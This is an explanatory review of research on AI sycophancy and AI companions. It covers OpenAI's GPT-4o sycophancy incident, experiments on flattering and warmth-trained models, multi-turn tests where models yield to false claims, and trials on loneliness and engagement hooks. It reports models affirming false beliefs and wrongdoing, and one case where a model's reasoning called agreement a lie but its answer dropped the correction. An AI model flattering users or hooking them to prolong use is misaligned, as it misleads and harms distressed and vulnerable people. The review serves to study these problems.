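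OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) added that the updated model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It therefore did more than comfort people, and could confirm a frightened user's fears as well as praise another user's reckless plan.

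The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The formula for the trained model shows how a modest change in reward could have had a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward scores a careful answer 0.3 higher than a comforting one. If β is 0.1 and the two answers were equally likely before training, the trained chatbot gives the comforting answer about 5 per cent of the time. If a new signal adds 0.4 to the comforting answer's reward, it scores 0.1 higher than the careful one, and the chatbot gives it about 73 per cent of the time.

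OpenAI's checks before the launch did not stop the update. Its standard test results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

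Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and neither account includes a test of the thumbs-up signal by itself. The episode is therefore better evidence that a company can miss sycophancy than that any single factor caused it.

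### What affirming answers do to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports the best-known experiments on how sycophancy affects users. The researchers studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a chatbot affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image rather than a factual claim the user has made. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, it contradicts the user but still tells them what they wanted to hear.

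The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the action 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 per cent higher. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. The human rate for these posts was zero because the researchers had selected them for that verdict. On statements describing harmful acts such as deception or forgery, the models endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirmed users 49 per cent more often than humans did, seems to be an average of these three results in percentage points.

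They then ran three preregistered experiments, with 2,405 people in all. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how much difference a sycophantic reply made, compared with a disapproving one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
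|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had seen the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of the rest. People still rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality and were about 13 per cent more willing to return for similar advice. Many would have given a thumbs-up to an answer that made them less likely to mend the relationship. Some called the sycophantic model objective or fair.

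The effect was much smaller in people's own conflicts than in imagined ones, and the researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. They also didn't include a neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Tappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial* that in one experiment the researchers instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's conduct as morally unacceptable, which is harsher than most people's friends would be. The difference between the two chatbots' effects may therefore be due as much to one chatbot's condemnation as to the other's flattery.

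Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the missing comparison with people who used no chatbot. Each of their 1,500 participants faced ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger, or how to update a belief on new evidence. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided without help, others consulted an ordinary chatbot, and others consulted one instructed to be more sycophantic.

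The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who began with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using it than people who decided alone. They also became slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 per cent of whom had predicted that AI advice would drive people apart. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but it did not leave them further apart than people who had no chatbot.

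Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, and still learn from the facts and counterarguments that come with it. Flattery does more damage when it exceeds what they are used to. But few people are frightened or ashamed when they choose an investment in an experiment. The Swiss patient had little reason to look for a counterargument in an answer that let him stay at home.

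Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the sycophantic chatbot, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable. These findings could both hold if people prefer approval to condemnation but tire of approval beyond the usual amount. Training on ratings would then push chatbots up to a comfortable level of agreement and no further, though that level could still be too high for someone who needs to hear that they are wrong.

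### Training a model to be warm

Developers can also make a model more agreeable without using ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Nature, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, telling it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten replies.

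They tested each model before and after this training on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The warm versions made more mistakes on all four. Error rates rose by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 8.6 on medical questions and 7.4 on average. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when users also said they were sad, and was 11 points when users stated a wrong belief.

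In one example, a user who feels down about everything says he thinks the Earth is flat. The original model explains that it is a sphere, but the warm model says it is sorry he feels that way and tells him he is right. The team's summary, Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives a medical example. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models will call the claim a hoax, but a warm one may treat it as a fascinating possibility.

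Further tests ruled out some simpler explanations. The warm models did about as well as before on general knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which got worse at general knowledge. They refused harmful requests just as often. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold, concise style, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it to be, also caused errors, but fewer and less consistently.

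Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when being kind, so a model that learns from human writing may associate kindness with agreement. But they defined warmth to include validating language as well as empathy and informality, so their experiment does not fully separate a friendly tone from a habit of telling people they are right. Commercial developers may also use more sophisticated methods that avoid the problem.

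### How current models hold up

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested sycophancy in much longer conversations. A language model played a mistaken, confident and persistent user, who could challenge the tested model for up to 25 turns with a new argument each time. Half of the 200 opening questions assumed something factually false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and the other half assumed a stereotype. The table shows how often each model had endorsed the false assumption after five and after 25 turns.

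| Model | False fact, 5 turns | False fact, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

Between 2 and 8 percentage points of the false-fact figures come from models that did not state the correct position at the start, which is ignorance rather than sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 5 judged every conversation, including its own, though a human who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88. Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, but someone like Daniel may well keep asking, and five turns is an ordinary length for a conversation.

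Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Tang and colleagues analysed cases in which a model gave in and its reasoning could be read, and found that the correct position still appeared in the reasoning in 50 to 89 per cent of them. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the answer left the correction out. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, but these cases suggest that more knowledge would not be enough to stop chatbots giving in.

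Emotional appeals had the strongest link with yielding. The model's position weakened in 44.3 per cent of the turns that used one. Because the simulated user chose its own tactics, emotional appeals may have come when the model's position was already weakening. Still, the result fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding about sadness, and it is worrying because distressed people are the most likely to ask for reassurance.

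A company's own audit can give much more favorable results. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Anthropic scored its Claude Opus 5.5 model at 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is less sycophantic, and its predecessor, Opus 5, at 1.77. Each score is an average of about 4,000 automated investigations. Anthropic looked for unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or apology, whereas Tang and colleagues measured what happens when a user keeps pushing, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other. The difference between the two Claude models is also small, and the published averages have no margins of error.

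Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones, so the comparison found no evidence that commercial pressure is making chatbots steadily more flattering.

### When warmth is good advice

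People often need to hear something kind, and it is often true. If a woman leaves a party early because of a panic attack and asks whether she was rude, "you did nothing wrong" may be the most accurate reply. A measure that counted every supportive sentence as sycophancy would penalise good advice. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that endorsing a user's actions is not always harmful in response to ordinary requests.

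Researchers have dealt with this mainly by testing cases where agreement is known to be wrong. Shapira and colleagues count agreement as sycophantic only if the user's belief is false. Ibrahim and colleagues and Tang and colleagues used questions that have established answers or contain assumptions a good answer should reject. This avoids counting justified support as sycophancy, but it excludes most personal questions, which have no established answer. The Reddit verdicts are a substitute, but strangers who hear one side of a story may judge more harshly than the facts deserve.

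Cheng and colleagues also had some participants read a warm, human-sounding reply and others a neutral, machine-like one. In either tone, the reply could approve or disapprove of what the user had done. The verdict affected whether people thought they were right and whether they wanted to make amends, but tone made no significant difference. Together with Ibrahim and colleagues' results, this suggests that a warm tone alone does little harm to a reader's judgement, but that training a model to be warm can change what it tells people.

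Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence in the conversations they studied that flattery or validation made critical information easier to accept. Supporters of validation might still argue that people accept criticism more readily from someone who has first been kind to them. This is plausible, and therapists rely on something like it. The conversations in the study were mostly about decisions on money and policy, and the effect might be stronger when someone is upset.

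We can also judge approval as reassurance by how informative it is. Suppose half the people who bring a quarrel to a chatbot are in the wrong, and it approves of 90 per cent of those who are in the right. If it also approves of 51 per cent of those in the wrong, as the models did on the Reddit posts, then 36 per cent of the people who receive its approval are in the wrong. If it instead approved of only 5 per cent of those in the wrong, that share would fall to about 5 per cent. The chatbot could still be just as warm to everyone, and its approval would be much better evidence that someone was in the right.

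### Changes in training that reduce sycophancy

The most direct remedy is to lower the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic, though it does not remove any sycophancy the model already had. In the headache example, if the user is wrong, the penalty is 0.405, which cancels the reward gap and returns the probability of the comforting answer to 50 per cent.

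They have not tested their version in a full training run, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward and then picking the best of several answers. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when users only hint at what they believe or when an answer agrees by leaving things out. A model may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Somebody also has to know that the user's belief is false, and the person labelling the training data usually won't know that when the belief is about a three-day headache.

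Developers can also rely less on human approval, for instance by having another model judge answers against written principles. Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports this, because the bias comes from people's preferences. But Williams and colleagues tried a judge with written principles as one of their filters, and no filter was clearly best across their tasks.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding models for being warm and accurate together, or training them on examples of kind disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies. A model trained this way could tell the man with the headache that three days of pain sounds miserable, then ask whether his vision has changed. It is still unclear whether such training would keep a model both warm and accurate.

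## AI companions and loneliness over time

A warm and accurate chatbot could still leave Ruth worse off if it replaced time with other people. Her daughter suspects that it has, but Ruth thinks it fills hours that would otherwise have been empty. Many families could have the same disagreement. Companion services have together attracted hundreds of millions of users, according to Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), and many other people now discuss their troubles with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

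### Two hypotheses

If Ruth is right, the companion meets a need that would otherwise go unmet, because nobody else was going to talk to her at nine in the evening. Psychologists call this social compensation. Her daughter thinks the companion takes time or effort that Ruth would otherwise have given to people, which is known as the displacement hypothesis.

AI companions could displace human contact in three ways. They could take up time that people could otherwise spend with others. They could also weaken the motive to seek company, because loneliness is unpleasant and, like hunger, pushes people to do something about it. Someone whose companion has eased the feeling may not get round to ringing a friend. Finally, companions could remove occasions for contact. If someone asks a chatbot how long to roast a chicken instead of ringing their daughter, they also miss the chat about the grandchildren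 that would have followed.

The two hypotheses make different predictions. If companions compensate, people who use them should see as much of others as before, the most isolated should gain most, and taking the companion away should make users lonelier. If companions displace, users should see less of other people, and at least some should start seeing more of them again when the companion is taken away. Both could be true of different people, or of the same person at different times. Ruth may lose nothing by talking to the companion on Monday, but skip choir practice to talk to it on Thursday.

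### Relief after a single conversation

The best-known evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). User reviews of companion apps suggested that the apps helped, and the researchers then ran experiments in which people reported how lonely they felt before and after a short conversation. The journal version (2026) reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, while watching YouTube videos did not help.

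The team also tested different versions of the chatbot, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A bot instructed to be useless had no effect on loneliness, and a helpful but unempathetic one reduced it slightly. A bot that was helpful, empathetic, friendly and upbeat reduced it most, after one 15-minute conversation. In a further study, people talked to this humanlike bot for 15 minutes every day for a week, with similar results.

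These comparisons make it unlikely that people felt better merely because they had spent 15 minutes typing. But part of the difference could come from annoyance at the useless bot. The human comparison was also just one brief chat with a stranger, which is a low standard for human company. And a week is too short for a friendship to fade, so experiments like these can detect whether AI companions comfort people, but not whether they displace friends.

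### Two weeks with a peer, a chatbot or a diary

Li and her colleagues at the University of British Columbia ran a preregistered experiment with 296 students in their first semester, when many have left their old friends and not yet made new ones (*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, 2025). For two weeks, some texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, some texted a chatbot named Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence a day in a diary. The *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* later published the results.

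The researchers designed the chatbot Sam to be an ideal friend that listened, validated feelings and checked in. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9 per cent among students who texted a peer, but by about 2 per cent among those who texted Sam and those who kept a diary. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students still felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the diary.

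Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a shortage of kind words can't explain the result. Students, however, expressed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter. The trial didn't test this directly, because no group had human partners they couldn't support.

Another, more practical explanation is that a fellow student can invite you to a study group, as Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. A third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details at the end. The human pairs had also met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, which may have given them an advantage over students who only had Sam. Most participants were not very lonely to begin with.

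Students who texted Sam ended up no lonelier than students who kept a diary, so the result is not evidence of harm. It does count against the claim that a companion can replace a friend.

### How relief can leave loneliness unchanged

De Freitas and Li may both be right, because they measured loneliness over different periods. Someone who has just finished a pleasant conversation can truthfully report feeling less lonely. The questionnaire Li used asks more generally about feeling left out or lacking companionship, and one pleasant conversation may not change those answers.

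As an invented example, suppose a conversation lowers Ruth's loneliness by 20 points on a 100-point scale, and half of the remaining relief wears off every two hours. After six hours, 2.5 points are left, and by the next evening almost none. She can therefore get the full 20 points every night for two weeks and be as lonely on the fifteenth day as she was at the start. The relief still averages about 2.4 points over the whole day, and a hedonist would count all of it.

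Suppose the companion also replaces one evening a week with a friend, and each of those evenings would have lastingly reduced her loneliness by 0.1 points, because friends remember things and call back. After two weeks she has lost 0.2 points, far less than she gains. After about 24 weeks the loss equals the average daily relief, and after a year it is more than twice as large. With these numbers, every trial lasting a month or less would show a net benefit.

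### Trials that last a month

In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab worked with OpenAI on a four-week trial with 981 people. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The voice versions seemed at first to reduce loneliness more than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. 404 Media quotes the overall finding that higher daily use went with "higher loneliness, dependence, and problematic use, and lower socialization".

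That finding comes from a randomised trial in which the researchers assigned the chatbot's voice and the conversation topic, but participants chose how long to talk. Lonelier people may have chosen to talk more. Everyone had a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show how participants would have fared without one.

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) describes a trial in which one group of French adults was asked to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while another group carried on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports 12,365 participants, with about half in each group. The trial's public registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026), lists contact with people in real life among the planned outcomes, so the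 trial bears directly on whether AI conversations displace that contact.

The people who talked to AI enjoyed it, but they became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the comparison group. They also showed more signs of depression, ate more dinners alone, and spent less time in person with friends and family. This is the clearest experimental evidence so far that a chatbot can comfort people while harming their wider interests.

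Fréget told Osmonbekov that the conversations might sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to go out or call somebody. If so, the cause may be that people spent a month focusing on their own problems every day, and keeping a diary might have had the same effect. The French trial, unlike Li's, had no diary group. Its participants also talked about personal matters because the researchers asked them to, whereas Ruth chose to.

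Whether people choose emotional support from AI may matter a good deal. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial with the same three kinds of conversation as Fang's. Support from AI was better only for people who chose it, but it shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. Many of them would not have sought support unprompted, since it accounted for 43 per cent of conversations in the group with personal topics but under 10 per cent in the group that could talk about anything.

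### Giving up AI for two weeks

Researchers can also test for displacement by taking the technology away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They asked half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other half for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and detected messages participants sent to ChatGPT from other devices.

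Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. This is a small change, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile of loneliness. People in this group also had more in-person contact and felt better supported. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

These people did not have AI lovers, and only about 3 per cent of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. AI seems to have replaced some of their occasions for contact with other people, like Ruth's question about the chicken. Some reported asking relatives for recipes or thinking through ideas with colleagues. But only 7.7 per cent of those who described their two weeks mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have got from AI, and 42 per cent noticed little or no change in their social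 lives.

The groups also differed in ways that make the result less certain. People could earn $80 for two weeks without AI but $5.71 for one day, and they knew what they had given up. About 86 per cent of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent of the one-day group. However, Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in people's general mood, which we might expect to improve if the money had simply cheered them up.

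| Trial | Length | Compared with | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | One 15-minute chat | Another person, videos, other bots | Fell about as much as with a person |
| Li | Two weeks | A peer or a diary | Fell no more than with a diary |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | Other kinds of chatbot | Higher among heavy users |
| Fréget and colleagues | 28 days | Life as usual | Rose |
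| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI | One day without AI | Fell slightly |

Much of the disagreement in the table comes from what each study compared the companion with (third column). A companion does better than a video, about as well as a diary over two weeks, and worse than a fellow student.

### Two studies of Character.AI users

Unlike these trials, two surveys from Stanford followed people who had chosen a companion and stayed with it for a long time. The participants used Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, including friends, lovers, mentors and therapists.

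The earlier study, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 1,131 American adults, 237 of whom also donated their chats. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026. Only 12 per cent said companionship was their main reason for using the service, but 51 per cent described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner", so a survey that asked only about motives would miss much of the companionship.

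People who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being than others who used them equally intensively. Zhang and colleagues identified companionship use in three ways. The coefficient was −0.48 based on people's stated main purpose, −0.32 based on how they described the relationship, and −0.27 based on the chats they donated. In the survey data, more intensive users had higher well-being overall, but among people who came mainly for companionship, well-being was about the same at every level of use. The measure of intensity includes being proud of using chatbots, so it may partly reflect a cheerful outlook.

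People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, as the compensation hypothesis predicts. But Zhang and colleagues found no sign that this companionship weakened the link between having few confidants and low well-being, which it should have done if it made up for missing friends.

Stanford's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* goes further than the data in saying that users with limited social networks "felt more lonely after" seeking emotional support from chatbots. Zhang and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they could not establish whether the loneliness came before or after the chatbot use. For a person with an average number of confidants, well-being was 0.25 higher with each step up in intensity of use. The increase was 0.36 for people one standard deviation below that average and 0.14 for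 people one above it. Intensive use in general, as opposed to use for companionship, was therefore most strongly associated with greater well-being among people with few confidants. This could count in favour of chatbots, but the researchers interpret it as a sign that heavy use may weaken the benefit of having friends.

Their second study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It explicitly tested for displacement, that is, whether people more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and whether this reduced time was in turn associated with lower well-being. The figures below are in standard deviations.

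| Involvement with chatbots | Link with time in person | Link between time in person and well-being | Indirect link with well-being | Remaining direct link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Companionship | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The indirect link is the product of the two before it, so for intensity it is about −0.024 (−0.17 × 0.14). Even if displacement caused all of this, a user one standard deviation more involved than average would drop only from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 49th. The indirect links make up only about 30 per cent of the total, although the paper's abstract attributes the lower well-being mainly to less time with people. The direct links are larger but not statistically significant.

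A bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues measured time in person only in the second survey, together with current chatbot use. A user whose best friend had moved away would show the same pattern of less time with people and more chatbot use, even if the chatbot had not displaced any time with people. Once the researchers accounted for earlier well-being and current use, chatbot use a year earlier did not directly predict current well-being. In a further check, the association shrank as the estimate relied more on earlier use. We would expect this if people's present circumstances determine how much they use chatbots, but also if only recent use matters.

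### What dropout does to the follow-up

Nearly 63 per cent of the original users did not take part in the second survey. Many could not be reached, since about 60 per cent of the first group were no longer active on the recruitment website. But at the start, the users who returned had used chatbots less intensively, had lower well-being, and were more often single than those who did not return.

Dropout like this can create a negative association where none existed. Contented heavy users are the best evidence against harm, and they were especially likely to drop out. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they had measured, but not for unmeasured ones, such as a new job that left someone too busy for surveys. Dropout also makes the averages misleading. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, partly because happier people left.

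### When loneliness comes first

Lonely people have more reason to seek a companion, so users could be lonelier than other people even if companions help. Imagine 1,000 adults, of whom 200 are lonely. Sixty of the lonely adults and 80 of the others start using a companion, which ends the loneliness of 15 users and makes nobody lonelier. A survey would then find that 32 per cent of users were lonely (45 of 140), compared with 16 per cent of non-users (140 of 860). The companion would appear to double the risk of loneliness even though it had reduced it.

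In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year, which let them see whether changes in chatbot use came before or after changes in loneliness. People who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

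The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore easier to believe than the evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness, which depends on one survey question. Folk told 404 Media that the effects in both directions were small. He compared chatbots to "social junk food", but cautioned against describing the results as a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could drive both loneliness and chatbot use. A divorce, for example, could make someone lonely in March and lead them to install a companion app in April. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory.

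The French trial is stronger evidence than any of the surveys because it assigned people at random, so loneliness did not decide who talked to AI. But it tested a month of conversations that people were asked to have, and Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of going without an assistant that people used mostly for practical tasks. Neither study measured how several years with a companion she chose herself would affect someone like Ruth.

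### Attachment and addiction

A 2026 review of 12 studies concluded that the evidence does not show that users of AI companions are attached or addicted in the true sense, though reports often describe them that way. Psychologists usually use "attachment" to mean a bond with a particular figure whom a person turns to for safety and is distressed to be separated from. Addiction involves losing control over a habit and continuing it despite the harm. Someone can talk to a chatbot every day and be fond of it without meeting either description.

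The Character.AI follow-up suggests that many users can stop. Of the 439 people who answered the second survey, 108 had given up the service. In the first survey, users on average slightly disagreed that they felt out of touch when they hadn't talked to their chatbots for a while (3.54 on a seven-point scale). They tended to agree that they would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available (4.97). These users seem fond of their chatbots rather than dependent on them, though an average can hide a smaller group for whom stopping is much harder.

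Continued use is also hard to interpret, because some apps put emotional pressure on people who try to leave. People can want to go back to a companion without liking the conversations. Kirk and colleagues examined this difference between wanting and liking in a trial.

### Who may gain and who may lose

The case for companions is most plausible for people who have little human contact to displace. Discussing the trial with new students, Dunn says that university offers many chances to meet people, so companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some older adults. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older people talked to an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness, but mentions no comparison group. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that De Freitas considers older people and men in their teens and twenties the loneliest groups, and thinks chatbots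 for them would need careful instructions and perhaps regulation. A 19-year-old man who stays in with a companion may lose more than a housebound 90-year-old woman, because he may miss the years in which most people make their friends.

Ruth is somewhere between them. She lives alone, but she has a daughter, grandchildren and a choir that may still have room for her. Zhang and colleagues observe that when a user gives time to a companion, friends and relatives also lose company and support. Ruth's choir, for example, has one fewer singer. The net-effect formula leaves out these losses because it counts only the user's gains and losses.

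People who have relied on AI for longer may have more to regain. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, while their daily hours of use made no difference. One explanation is that people lose the habit of asking others for help slowly, so recent users still have it.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, studied 183 people and linked a companion's social effects to how humanlike they considered it. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes research in which companions that imitate emotional intelligence improved users' mental health but may have harmed their relationships with other people. Both effects were stronger when the companion appeared through augmented reality instead of plain text.

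The most worrying group are people in distress who confide only in a chatbot. In the first Character.AI study, Zhang and colleagues found that the link between companionship and lower well-being was clearest among users who disclosed the most, at least when companionship was measured by users' stated main purpose. Of the donated conversations with a high level of disclosure, 61 per cent involved emotional distress and 18 per cent involved suicidal thoughts. Unhappy people have more to confide, so confiding may not have caused their unhappiness. But a friend who hears such things can visit or insist that the person see a doctor. If a user feels calmer after telling a chatbot and tells nobody else, no one who could help in these ways will know about the distress.

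## How companion products keep people coming back

A companion app can respond just as someone is about to put it down, so the length of a conversation may reflect how well the app prolongs it as well as its value to the user. Bread is different because a loaf does nothing to make the shopper buy another, so repeat purchases are reasonable evidence that it is good for the shopper. A company could point to Ruth's two hours an evening as evidence that its companion is good for her, since she can stop whenever she likes, but the app may be part of the reason she doesn't.

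### When use rises and benefit falls

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model a user with two sets of preferences. Considered preferences reflect whether an activity is worth the time and determine whether the user opens the app. Impulsive preferences respond to whatever comes next and can keep a session going after the considered ones would have ended it. A company that records only behaviour cannot tell which preferences produced a long session.

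Suppose each of the first 20 minutes of Ruth's conversation with a companion is worth one point to her, compared with whatever else she would be doing. After that she would rather ring her daughter or go to bed, so each further minute loses her half a point. Whenever she is about to stop, the companion offers a hook, such as an unfinished story, and with probability h she stays another ten minutes. She stays for an average of h/(1−h) extra ten-minute blocks.

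| Chance that the hook works (h) | Average minutes | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | +20 |
| 0.5 | 30 | +15 |
| 0.75 | 50 | +5 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 110 | −25 |

Raising h from 0 to 0.75 multiplies her time on the app by 2.5 and removes three-quarters of the benefit. If h is above 0.8, she would be better off never opening the app, and if she realises this she will quit. Kleinberg and his colleagues found the same pattern in their model: a platform's changes can steadily raise engagement until users abruptly leave.

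Use can also rise for good reasons. If livelier conversation made 30 minutes worthwhile instead of 20, Ruth would stay for 30 minutes and gain 30 points. With a hook that works half the time, she gains only 15 points, but the company records the same average use of 30 minutes.

The harm depends on what else the person could be doing. If Ruth has nobody to ring and can't sleep, the extra minutes may do her no harm. The same hook does more harm to a student with an exam in the morning.

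### Setting the dose of friendliness

Psychologists make a related distinction between liking, the pleasure of an experience, and wanting, the drive to seek it or continue. The two usually rise and fall together, but they can diverge, most severely in drug addiction and gambling. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they diverge when people talk repeatedly to a chatbot that acts as if it wants to be their friend.

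To vary that behaviour precisely, the researchers assembled thousands of pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship with the user and the other avoiding it. The relationship-seeking replies included humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal investment in the user. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the researchers used the pairs to train another such list, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the model's internal numbers partway through processing makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely.

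A multiplier, λ, sets how much of the vector is added to the model. At λ = 1 the researchers add the full vector, and at 0 the model behaves as usual. At −1 they subtract the full vector, which makes the chatbot cold and formal. Written instructions could have a similar effect, but users can override them by asking for a different style. In simulated tests, such requests shifted the behaviour of models with written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale, and that of steered models by less than a quarter of a point. In a check with 297 people, participants perceived more relationship-seeking as λ rose.

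In the main trial, researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions of the model Llama-3.1-70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

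### Wanting more and liking less

After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people found the relationship-seeking versions somewhat less engaging than before and the relationship-avoiding ones somewhat more. People did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful at any stage.

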